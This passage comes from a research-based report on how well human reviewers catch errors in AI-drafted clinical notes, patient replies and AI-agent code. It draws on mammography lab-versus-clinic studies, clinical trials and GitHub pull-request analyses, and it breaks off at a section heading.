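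Using experts removes only the first term. List's example is the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction overpays because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value. Professional bidders avoid it in their own market and in an experiment that copies the auctions they know, but they overpay in an unfamiliar lab format. Their skill depends partly on the setting, so a physician may not check as well in an unfamiliar test as at work.

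The lab's advantage is that the experimenter can ensure the treatment happens as planned. Suppose a hospital adds highlights to AI-drafted notes and the physicians catch no more errors. They may have read the highlighted lines and still missed the errors, or they may have switched the highlights off. Some may have shared tips with colleagues in the comparison group. A lab experimenter can rule out all of this and knows where every error is. List adds that a field experiment also has a generalization problem, since a result from one firm's customers in one year may not hold for other customers later.

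This is a good argument for using the lab to find mechanisms. It is less helpful for predicting levels of performance, because the equation doesn't give the size of each term. Estimating those sizes requires measuring the same people in both settings.

### The same radiologists and the same images

Some of the best measurements come from mammography, the X-ray screening of women for breast cancer. Radiologists in these studies work directly from the image, with no fluent AI text that might persuade them. The studies are therefore evidence about how being tested changes expert performance, but not about how experts respond to an AI system's mistakes.

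A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that lead to a recall, is the hit rate. Specificity, the share of cancer-free women not recalled, is one minus the false alarm rate.

In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had earlier read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. Both sets contained more abnormal cases than ordinary screening does. The researchers compared the radiologists' recall decisions in the experiment with their original clinical ones. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = .035), and they also differed less from one another there (P < .01).

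Five years later, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, reached a more favourable conclusion about tests. They recruited ten experts, nine of them radiologists, with a median of 19 years' experience, from the public screening service in New South Wales, Australia. Each expert reread 200 examinations that they had themselves read at work during the previous five years. Five of them reread their set twice, at least four months apart, once in their own clinic and once in a lab with matching equipment. Both times they could see the women's earlier mammograms, as they normally would. The other five reread theirs in the lab without the earlier mammograms.

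Soh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. They also had five other experts read one set twice under identical lab conditions to measure how consistent each expert was. For two readings, W equals (1 + r)/2, where r is their rank correlation, so unrelated readings give a W of about 0.5, not 0. The last column below converts each W to r.

| Readings compared | W | Rank correlation |
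|---|---|---|
| Original work and test in the clinic, with prior images | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Original work and test in the lab, with prior images | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Original work and test in the lab, without prior images | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Same lab test taken twice, with prior images | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Soh and colleagues call the first two figures acceptable agreement. Both are modest in absolute terms, but so is the agreement between two readings of the same images under the same conditions. Much of the disagreement between test and clinic is therefore ordinary inconsistency in expert judgment. Median sensitivity was higher in the tests than in the clinic. The difference was not statistically significant, but with at most 20 cancers per reader, the study could easily have missed a real one.

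### Why the two studies point different ways

The radiologists in the study by Gur and colleagues had access in the clinic, but not in the experiment, to software that marks suspicious areas. Soh and colleagues think this may explain why the radiologists performed better in the clinic. They point to the same problem in an older study by Rutter and Taplin, in which radiologists had ultrasound and magnified images only in the clinic. Soh and colleagues kept the information the same in both settings, except where they deliberately removed the prior images.

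Removing those images lowered agreement with the original readings. Different people read with and without them, so differences between readers may explain some of the drop, but other evidence also shows that prior images matter. In an experiment described by Imaging Technology News, 12 radiologists read 160 mammograms significantly better when they could see earlier ones, which could reduce unnecessary recalls by up to 44 percent. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most earlier studies found that prior images reduce false alarms and leave sensitivity unchanged. An expert without the usual background information may therefore find as many problems but raise more false alarms.

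The choice of cases can favour either the lab or the clinic. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that the reader had missed. This selection fixes clinical sensitivity at 50 percent (somewhat higher in the five sets for which they couldn't find enough missed cancers). Suppose a reader normally finds 80 percent of cancers and all cancers are equally hard to find. The reader would find about 16 of these 20 in the lab, so measured sensitivity would rise from 50 to 80 percent even though the reader had not changed. Missed cancers are usually harder than average, so the real rise would be smaller, but some of the apparent benefit of being tested may still come from this selection. A set made up mostly of cancers that the readers had caught would favour the clinic instead.

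Another possible reason for the higher sensitivity is that people may look harder when they know someone will score their answers. Soh and colleagues could not rule this out. They also could not rule out an effect from cancers being much more common in the test set than in ordinary screening, where there are about seven per 1,000 women. Evans and colleagues studied the effect of cancer frequency directly by inserting test cases into clinical work. Where the experts take the test seems to matter little. Agreement was almost the same in their own clinic and in the lab, and *Radiologist Self-training*, which covers 562 test readings by Australian radiologists, found no significant overall difference between readings done at workshops and those done at the readers' own workplaces.

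In an experiment on AI-drafted notes, physicians may miss more errors than they would at work because they don't have the patient's chart, but they may also miss fewer because they know researchers are counting the errors they miss. These effects can cancel out, so a lab miss rate that matches the one at work doesn't prove that the lab reproduced the work.

### Do the best people in a test do best at work?

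Even if a test gives the wrong error rate, an organisation might still want to use it to find its strongest and weakest reviewers. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) examined this with 83 American radiologists in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*. Each radiologist read one of four test sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them later read a fifth set. The researchers compared the results with the radiologists' records from ordinary practice.

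The radiologists performed much better at work than on the test sets. In practice, their sensitivity averaged 87 percent and their specificity 91 percent. On the test sets, average sensitivity was between 72 and 83 percent and average specificity between 62 and 69 percent. The test cases were harder than ordinary ones, so the artificial setting need not explain the gap. When the same images were first read in the clinic, mostly by other radiologists, sensitivity was 73 to 83 percent and specificity only 47 to 62 percent.

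Radiologists' rankings did not transfer well either. The rank correlation between test and practice was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Noise may partly explain the low correlation for sensitivity, because the clinical data included only 26 cancers for the average radiologist. It is a weaker explanation for specificity, because the clinical data included about 3,500 cancer-free examinations per radiologist, and test specificity ranged from 30 to 97 percent, too widely for chance alone. A more likely reason is that radiologists change their threshold for flagging an examination when they take a test, so someone who flags many examinations there may flag few at work.

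The test sets that combined fewer cancers with harder ones predicted performance in practice better, with correlations of 0.46 for sensitivity and 0.24 for specificity. These estimates are very uncertain (the 95 percent interval for sensitivity runs from 0.16 to 0.69), but the result makes sense because cancers that everyone finds can't separate good readers from poor ones. A test for people who check AI outputs would probably also work better with few errors and no obvious ones. It would have to be long for each reviewer to see enough errors for a meaningful score.

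## Do clinicians catch the errors in AI-drafted notes and messages?

Many clinicians now check AI-written text every day, unlike the radiologists in the mammography studies. Language models draft replies to patients' messages and summaries of hospital stays, and "ambient scribes" record a visit and draft the note. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that the safety of AI-drafted notes depends on two assumptions: that reviewers can find the errors and that they actually do the review. They argue that the published evidence supports neither, because studies of real use have mostly measured time and burnout. Simulations have measured more directly how well clinicians catch errors, and a small trial made public later in October 2026 measured this during real care.

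### Replies to patients

Some health systems provide clinicians with AI-drafted replies to the messages patients send through an online portal. Biro and colleagues published a simulation of how physicians handle these drafts in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians corrected these errors before "sending" the replies.

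On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6 percent of the four faulty drafts. Each draft got past at least 13 of them, so one very hard draft doesn't explain the average. Only one physician corrected all four. In a survey, 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent agreed that they were safe to use.

Si and colleagues found almost the same miss rate, 65 percent, among online participants who judged claims with the help of one ChatGPT explanation. The tasks are too different to read much into the match, but it counts against the idea that only crowdworkers miss errors so often. The physicians were working on familiar material, though without real stakes or their usual knowledge of the patient.

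In real inboxes, clinicians don't use most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed software usage logs for 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City and found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4 percent. At Stanford Health Care, 162 clinicians tried similar drafts for five weeks in 2023, and on average they used a draft for 20 percent of the replies that had one available. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world pilots, where clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

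The freedom to ignore a draft matters because an error in an unused draft never reaches the patient:

escaped errors = faulty drafts × share of them used × miss rate among those used

Suppose clinicians answer 1,000 messages and 50 of the AI drafts contain an error. If they start every reply from the draft and miss two-thirds of the errors, about 33 errors reach patients. If they use only one draft in five, regardless of quality, and miss the same share of errors, they use ten faulty drafts and about 7 errors reach patients. A simulation that counts every uncorrected draft as sent resembles the first case, while the New York and Stanford inboxes are closer to the second.

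Clinicians may also discard bad drafts more often than good ones, which would further reduce the number of errors that get through. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations. The AI drafts often missed clinical context, which gives clinicians a reason to discard them.

But low use doesn't show that clinicians carefully checked the drafts they did use. Many drafts go unused for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that got no reply. Physicians there preferred short drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so either group might reject an accurate draft because of its style. Stanford counted a draft as used if the clinician clicked a button to start from it, whether they then rewrote every word or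 sent it unread.

Discarding drafts can raise the miss rate among those that remain. Suppose 40 of the 50 faulty drafts are obviously wrong and clinicians discard them all, while the other ten contain one hard-to-see error each. If clinicians use all ten and miss nine of the errors, the miss rate among the drafts they use is 90 percent, although only 9 of the 50 errors reach patients.

Two-thirds is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of all faulty drafts that end in a faulty message, but the logs give no reason to think it is too high for the drafts that clinicians choose to use. Low use may also limit faulty messages only temporarily. Use in New York rose from 12 to 20 percent after the health system refined its instructions to the model. If drafts become shorter and better suited to each reader without becoming more accurate, clinicians will discard fewer of the faulty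 ones.

### Hospital summaries edited in three minutes

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 admissions to NYU Langone Health, a large New York health system. Each admission had two versions of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that explains what happened to the patient during the stay. The patient's own physicians had written one version, and an AI tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the other. Ten residents, doctors still in specialist training, edited the summaries. A resident read the patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each version, without knowing which was which.

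Eight senior physicians, who also didn't know which was which, then compared the edited versions. They rated the AI versions as more complete but also as having more confabulations, meaning incorrect statements. In 129 of 200 comparisons, they saw no difference in confabulations. In 52 they thought the physician-written version had fewer, usually only slightly, and in 19 they thought the AI version had fewer. In discussions, they attributed many of the AI's confabulations to awkward language and events in the wrong order.

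Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they make now. The concern is reasonable, but the study did not measure what share of errors clinicians caught, because it compared the two versions only after editing. The AI drafts may have contained more errors before editing. The physicians who wrote the other versions also had the advantage of having treated the patients.

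The result also isn't good evidence of automation bias. The residents didn't know which text came from a machine, so unless the style gave it away, they couldn't have trusted it more for that reason. The study does show that three minutes of editing was not enough to make the AI versions as accurate as the physician-written ones. Clinicians might choose to take longer. In simulations covered by *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI documentation tools, they took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

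The software has changed since then. The older models couldn't fit long records, so the software gave them summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can take in much more text at once, and the drafts now link facts to the notes they come from. NYU Langone also planned a randomized trial in which only some clinicians would have the tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The trial would measure the quality of the notes and the time clinicians spend on them.

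Physicians who use such a tool in practice can also leave out its text. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford that gave 11 hospital physicians discharge summaries written with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians used AI text in 57 percent of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). That is far more than the one in five for patient messages. Discarding drafts therefore offers less protection here, and more depends on how well physicians check the text they use.

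### A trial in a working emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial that measured how well clinicians caught errors in real care. Researchers in a paediatric emergency department randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either put together from the usual templates or drafted by an open-weight language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians reviewed and signed the documents as part of the children's care.

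They edited 48 of the 58 drafts. How many errors they caught depended heavily on the kind of error.

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Caught | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 18% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 73% |

These numbers are small. If each error counts as an independent trial, the 95 percent interval for the miss rate is about 7 to 39 percent for additions and about 52 to 87 percent for abbreviations. The intervals still don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

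The most likely explanation is that a wrong expansion of an abbreviation looks right. Suppose a physician records a child's oxygen level as "97% RA", meaning room air, and the draft turns this into "97% on the right arm". The physician expects a phrase there, and this one is plausible. An invented symptom is easier to notice because it matches nothing the physician wrote or remembers. The emergency trial provides evidence from real work that supports the direction of Wen and colleagues' lab finding about errors that look right, but it didn't test this explanation.

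Together, the clinicians missed 20 of the 44 errors, or 45 percent. This is within the lab studies' range of 30 to 70 percent, but the agreement is partly luck, because the overall miss rate depends on the mix of errors. If clinicians kept missing each kind of error at the rate they did here, they would miss about 24 percent overall if nine-tenths of the errors were unsupported additions, and about 67 percent if nine-tenths were wrong abbreviations. A model update that changes the mix could therefore change the overall miss rate even if the clinicians read exactly as before.

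The raters judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records to be seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the result is still compatible with a serious error in up to about 5 percent of AI-assisted records. The clinicians may have checked most carefully where a mistake could do harm, or the drafts may have contained few dangerous errors in the first place. Only the first explanation would be a reason to rely on review if a worse model replaced this one. The trial also took place in only one department, and being studied may have made the clinicians more careful.

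### How many errors there are to catch

The number of errors left in signed notes also depends on how many the drafts contain. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected.

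| Type of error | Drafts with this error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination (something nobody said) | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information from the visit, wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About 32 percent of the drafts had at least one problem, but only 5.3 percent had a serious one, scored 4 or 5, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The base rate therefore depends on how errors are defined and counted. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues it was 22 percent, which is not extreme if minor problems count but is about four times the rate of serious errors at Davis.

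The physicians at Davis could report only the errors they noticed. If they overlooked some even when asked to look, the true rates are higher. The survey covered the drafts, so it can't show how many errors remained in the signed notes.

If 5.3 percent of all 7,545 drafts had a serious error, about 400 did. About 70 of those would still have had the error after signing at the emergency department's miss rate for unsupported additions, and about 290 at its miss rate for abbreviations. Taylor and colleagues conclude that careful review "remains imperative", but the pilot didn't measure how well physicians review drafts, which would determine whether the number is closer to 70 or 290.

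Such errors occur in more than one product. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes Lukac and colleagues' comparison of two AI scribes with usual documentation. Both scribes somewhat improved measures of burnout, but both continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies.

A study of an older technology, speech recognition, better measures what signing achieves. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every stage with it. They called an error clinically significant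 if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's future care.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 21 |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6 to 7.8 percent as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but the transcriptionists were responsible for most of the fall. The physicians roughly halved the remaining significant errors, from 41 to 21. This comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, since the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors. The physicians also typically signed almost a day after the corrected text came back, when they may have forgotten some of what they had dictated.

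A physician who uses an ambient scribe usually has no transcriptionist and is the only reviewer, so the relevant figure from the older study is the physicians' reduction of about half. This is close to the 55 percent of errors that clinicians caught in the emergency trial. The physicians in the older study removed only 29 percent of all remaining errors, but most of those errors were trivial. The physicians seem to have paid more attention to errors that mattered.

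### Why edits do not measure detection

Hospitals can easily count edits, because the software stores both the draft and the final note. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words, and they left 14.9 percent of the 960 notes with available data unedited. Individual physicians changed an average of anywhere from 1.9 to 69.3 percent of the words. A low average doesn't necessarily mean that a physician wasn't checking the drafts.

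But leaving a good draft alone is the right decision, and about two-thirds of the drafts that physicians rated had no problems. Physicians also edit drafts that contain no errors. They changed something in 85 percent of notes, far more than the share of rated drafts with any problem. (The two sets of notes were not the same, so the comparison is rough.)

Interviews help explain the extra edits. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described cutting repetition, replacing casual wording with medical terms and rearranging text to fit the record system. One said a note "shouldn't read like a transcript". In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians and classified 713 edited passages. Forty percent of the passages had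 changes to tests, procedures or orders, 30 percent to symptoms and 27 percent to medications. These subjects are medically important, but many of the edits added detail to a draft that wasn't wrong, such as by changing "cramping" to "cramping at night".

Guo and colleagues wanted to describe clinicians' edits, so they chose only notes that clinicians had edited, and their data don't measure the errors that clinicians overlooked. Clinicians changed an abbreviation in only 4.5 percent of the passages. The edits don't show whether the scribes seldom made mistakes with abbreviations or clinicians seldom noticed them, as in the emergency department.

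The share of words a clinician changes in a draft is a poor measure of whether they caught its errors. Suppose two physicians each receive a 300-word draft with a wrong dose. One changes 60 words to tighten the prose but leaves the dose as it is. The other changes only one word, to correct the dose. The first physician would score 60 times as high on this measure despite missing the error.

The NYU Langone study shows the same problem with real data. Residents changed 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the physician-written text, which Small and colleagues interpret as a sign that the AI drafts were better. The AI drafts were probably more complete, but after editing they still had more confabulations than the physician-written ones, so the lighter editing can't mean that they had fewer faults of every kind.

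Rating whole documents before and after editing is more informative than counting edits. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small trial in Kyoto, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had physicians prepare discharge documents for six simulated eye patients. Experts rated the unedited AI drafts lowest in overall quality and the physician-edited versions higher. Editing therefore improved the drafts, but the quality ratings don't measure what share of the errors the physicians removed.

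Editing can also make a draft worse. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced notes for 50 patient cases with and without AI drafts. The edited drafts scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.03 for notes written without AI and 4.34 for the unedited drafts. The physicians had probably cut some information that the raters considered useful. Deleting a correct statement can be a form of false alarm, and a study that counts only the errors removed will not record it.

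To measure how many errors clinicians catch, a study has to list the errors in the draft and check which ones remain in the signed version. The emergency trial and the study of dictated notes both did this, so they are better evidence of how well clinicians check drafts than the much larger sets of edits are.

### Information that is missing from the draft

Omissions were the most common problem in the Davis pilot, and missing details were the main concern in Stanford's pilot of hospital summaries. O'Kane and colleagues cite earlier research that found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of note sentences and omissions affecting 3.45 percent of transcript sentences. But 44 percent of the hallucinations could have caused major harm, compared with 17 percent of the omissions.

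O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise that something is absent. If a draft says that the patient has diabetes, the physician can ask whether that is true. One draft at Davis left out the patient's weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. To notice omissions like these, the physician has to remember the visit, or think of what a note for such a patient ought to contain, and compare that with the draft. This is much closer to writing the note again than to reading it, and physicians use a scribe to avoid that work.

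The argument is convincing, but there is little direct evidence for it, and the error counts from the dictated notes seem to go against it. Errors involving missing words fell by 24 percent between the transcriptionist's version and the signed one, those involving added words by 18 percent, and misheard words by 41 percent.

However, most of these errors involved only a word or two, and a missing word often leaves a sentence obviously broken. Omissions are harder to catch when the remaining text still reads smoothly. In one example from the study, a physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it. The sentence still read like a normal prescription, but for regular doses instead of doses only when needed.

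The physicians at Davis reported more omissions than any other error, but they were answering a direct survey question about whether the draft left out anything they would have included. A physician who signs an ordinary note doesn't get that question. Their answers show that physicians can find omissions when asked to look for them, but not that they would have found them otherwise.

An AI draft with an omission that escapes review may still be more complete than what a clinician would have written. O'Kane and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which AI left out less than clinicians did, and the senior physicians in the NYU Langone study also found the AI versions more complete. But a physician who leaves a symptom out of a note may have decided that it was unimportant, whereas nobody has made that decision if the AI leaves it out and the physician doesn't notice.

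## Do developers catch the errors in AI-written code?

Developers who check AI-written code have an advantage over physicians who check AI-written notes because they can run the code, and a faulty program may crash or fail a test. A wrong dose in a note looks much like a right one. Many developers also work in public, so researchers can study large numbers of their reviews. Researchers can learn a lot from these records about how people review code, but very little about which errors they miss.

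### What happens before a person looks

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, the store that holds a project's code. Its author may be a person or an AI coding agent, a system that edits files and runs commands on its own. Software first builds the program with the change included and runs the project's tests. It often scans the code for known kinds of fault as well, and on some projects an AI reviewer adds comments. A human reviewer then reads the changed lines and either approves them or asks for revisions. Once the change is acceptable, someone with permission merges it into the main code. Some projects require approval from a second person, while others let authors merge their own work. (Developers may also approve an agent's commands one by one while it works, which is a different task.)

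When tests run before review, the reviewer sees only the errors that the tests missed. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and the tests stop 15 of the faulty ones. The reviewer then sees 85 changes, 5 of them faulty, so the base rate has fallen from 20 percent to about 6 percent. If the reviewer catches two of the five, the reviewer's miss rate is 60 percent, but the tests and reviewer together have let through only 3 of the original 20 errors, or 15 percent. Software can therefore be fairly safe even when reviewers have a high miss rate, provided the tests are good.

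Agents often write tests as well as code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that 18.8 percent added or changed tests, compared with 4.5 percent of human-written ones. An agent that has misunderstood its task can write a test for the wrong behaviour, which its code will then pass. Reviewers seem to be aware of this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they put less weight on test coverage when a change was AI-written. For those changes, 55 percent considered it sufficient evidence to reason through the critical cases themselves, compared with 29 percent for human-written changes.

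*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites earlier research in which most of the defects that code reviewers found affected how easy the code was to understand and change, not what the program did. A reviewer may therefore leave many comments without finding a functional error.

### Experiments with known faults

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. Each participant saw either simple or complex code, with the revision labelled as written by either a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions.

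Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to record how 32 practitioners from 20 organisations read code. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file and no tests to run. The researchers took the code from versions of two popular projects that predate AI coding tools, and added faults to it. They labelled some passages as written by a fictional AI tool, so that the same passage was labelled for some participants but not others.

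Participants in Khojah and colleagues' study looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent where the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely someone reads, did not change. The researchers told participants that nobody would assess their performance, and did not measure how many faults they found. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped. But the label displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with the prompt.

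Rahman and colleagues describe two smaller experiments with students. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labeled as machine-written. In the other, 28 students repaired AI-written code, and those who knew an AI had written it put more effort into some kinds of validation and did better on some measures. So there is little evidence that developers approve code because a machine wrote it, and if anything they are a little more wary of it. This counts against automation bias, in the simple sense of trusting machines too much, as the main reason developers miss errors in AI-written code. Complexity is a better-supported reason, and it also affects the review of human-written code.

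Developers report a larger difference in how they treat AI-written and human-written code than experiments show. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61 percent said they needed more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If some doubt remained, 44 percent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one. The survey asked each person the same questions about both kinds of code, which may have encouraged people to report a difference. Singh and colleagues showed each developer only one label and recorded actual decisions, so their result is better evidence of behaviour.

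Experiments with labels can't show whether AI errors are harder to spot than human ones. Khojah and colleagues used only human-written code to isolate the effect of the label. Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which students approved up to 48 percent of a model's wrong programs, is more relevant to that question. But those programs solved self-contained problems, so judging them took no knowledge of a project, its history or its users.

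Working reviewers use their knowledge of the rest of the repository. Farrag found that 6.5 percent of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named an existing item elsewhere in the repository, such as a function the agent should have used. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. Khojah and colleagues deliberately removed links to other files, which made the comparison between labels cleaner but took away one way for experienced developers to notice that something is wrong.

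### Who reviews agents' work in public projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed pull requests on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, using only repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. It also made a separate comparison within the repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests. The table gives each group as a share of all pull requests in its column.

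| Recorded review | Agent-written, all popular repositories | Agent-written, repositories with both kinds | Human-written, repositories with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

In the repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 71 percent of the agents' pull requests received a review. Of those reviewed, 58 percent had comments only from AI reviewers and 8 percent only from people. People took part in the review of 30.1 percent of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8 percent of the human-written ones (last column). Human participation was therefore low whoever had written the code, which is a reason to doubt that people have stopped checking agents' work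 in particular.

The content of human comments differed much more. Instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, made up 26 percent of human comments on agent-written pull requests and 2 percent on human-written ones. Most of the rest fell into a category that Duma and colleagues call human review, which includes detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). A human comment therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked the code. A maintainer can also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues had no way to identify such cases and counted them as unreviewed.

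*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026. The share for human-written pull requests stayed at around 14 percent.

This 14 percent is far below the 69 percent of human-written pull requests in which Duma and colleagues found no human participation. Both figures are for human-written code, so the gap must come from which projects and pull requests the researchers chose and what they counted as a review, rather than from AI authorship. Neither figure is a dependable estimate of how much AI-written code goes unchecked. Comparing agents with people within one study is safer because the same counting rules apply to both.

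Even these comparisons can reverse, depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests were examined only by that developer, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if the developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. A developer who reads an agent's code before merging it is verifying an AI output, much like a physician who signs a draft about their own patient. But nobody else has looked at the code, and because the developer wrote the instructions, they may share any misunderstanding reflected in it.

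### Choosing what to check

A project with limited time may sensibly leave some changes unread. Suppose an agent submits 60 changes to documentation and tests and 40 changes to the program itself. One project reviews only the 40 program changes, and another reviews 40 changes chosen at random. Both have a no-review rate of 60 percent, but the second project leaves about 24 program changes unread.

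Agents get a different mix of work than human developers do. In a sample that Watanabe and colleagues classified by hand, 22 percent of Claude Code's pull requests changed documentation, compared with 14 percent of human-written ones, and 25 percent restructured code with the aim of leaving its behaviour unchanged, compared with 15 percent. Bug fixes and new features were about equally common in both groups. Some unreviewed agent changes are therefore probably low-risk, although restructuring code can still break a program.

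Developers also say that they choose what to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners did not reject AI-written pull requests as a class. Their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. These answers describe intentions, and they mix risk with convenience, since a small, well-explained change is easier to review but not necessarily more dangerous to leave unread. To learn whether projects check the riskiest changes most, researchers would have to compare review rates for changes of different risk within the same project. Duma and colleagues did not control for size or complexity, so their overall rates can't show whether developers skipped reviews sensibly or neglected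 them.

### What acceptance measures

Watanabe and colleagues compared 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 with 567 human-written ones by the same developers in the same 157 projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8 percent of the agent's pull requests and 91.0 percent of the human-written ones. Of the accepted pull requests, 54.9 percent of the agent's and 58.5 percent of the human-written ones needed no revision.

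The lower acceptance rate might look like evidence that reviewers catch more errors in agents' work. But the acceptance rate depends on three things:

acceptance rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p × m

where p is the share of faulty changes, f is the share of sound changes that reviewers reject, and m is the miss rate. Suppose 10 percent of the changes are faulty. An acceptance rate of 83.8 percent could then mean that reviewers missed 20 percent of the faulty changes and rejected 9 percent of the sound ones, or that they missed 80 percent of the faulty changes and rejected 16 percent of the sound ones.

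Reviewers do reject sound changes, often for good reasons. Watanabe and colleagues found that most rejections were due to the project's circumstances. For example, someone had solved the problem another way, or the pull request was too large. Farrag cites another study in which most rejections came from abandonment by reviewers, duplicate pull requests, and failed builds or tests. A failed build does reveal an error, but software detects it rather than a reviewer.

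The revisions are more informative. Of the agent's accepted pull requests, 45.1 percent needed changes, and 47.7 percent of those had revisions that fixed bugs, which is 21.5 percent of all accepted pull requests. So developers and their tools remove many errors from agents' code before merging it. To calculate a miss rate, we would also need to know how many bugs remained, and whether a person, a test or an AI reviewer had found the ones that developers fixed.

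### Slower reviews inside companies
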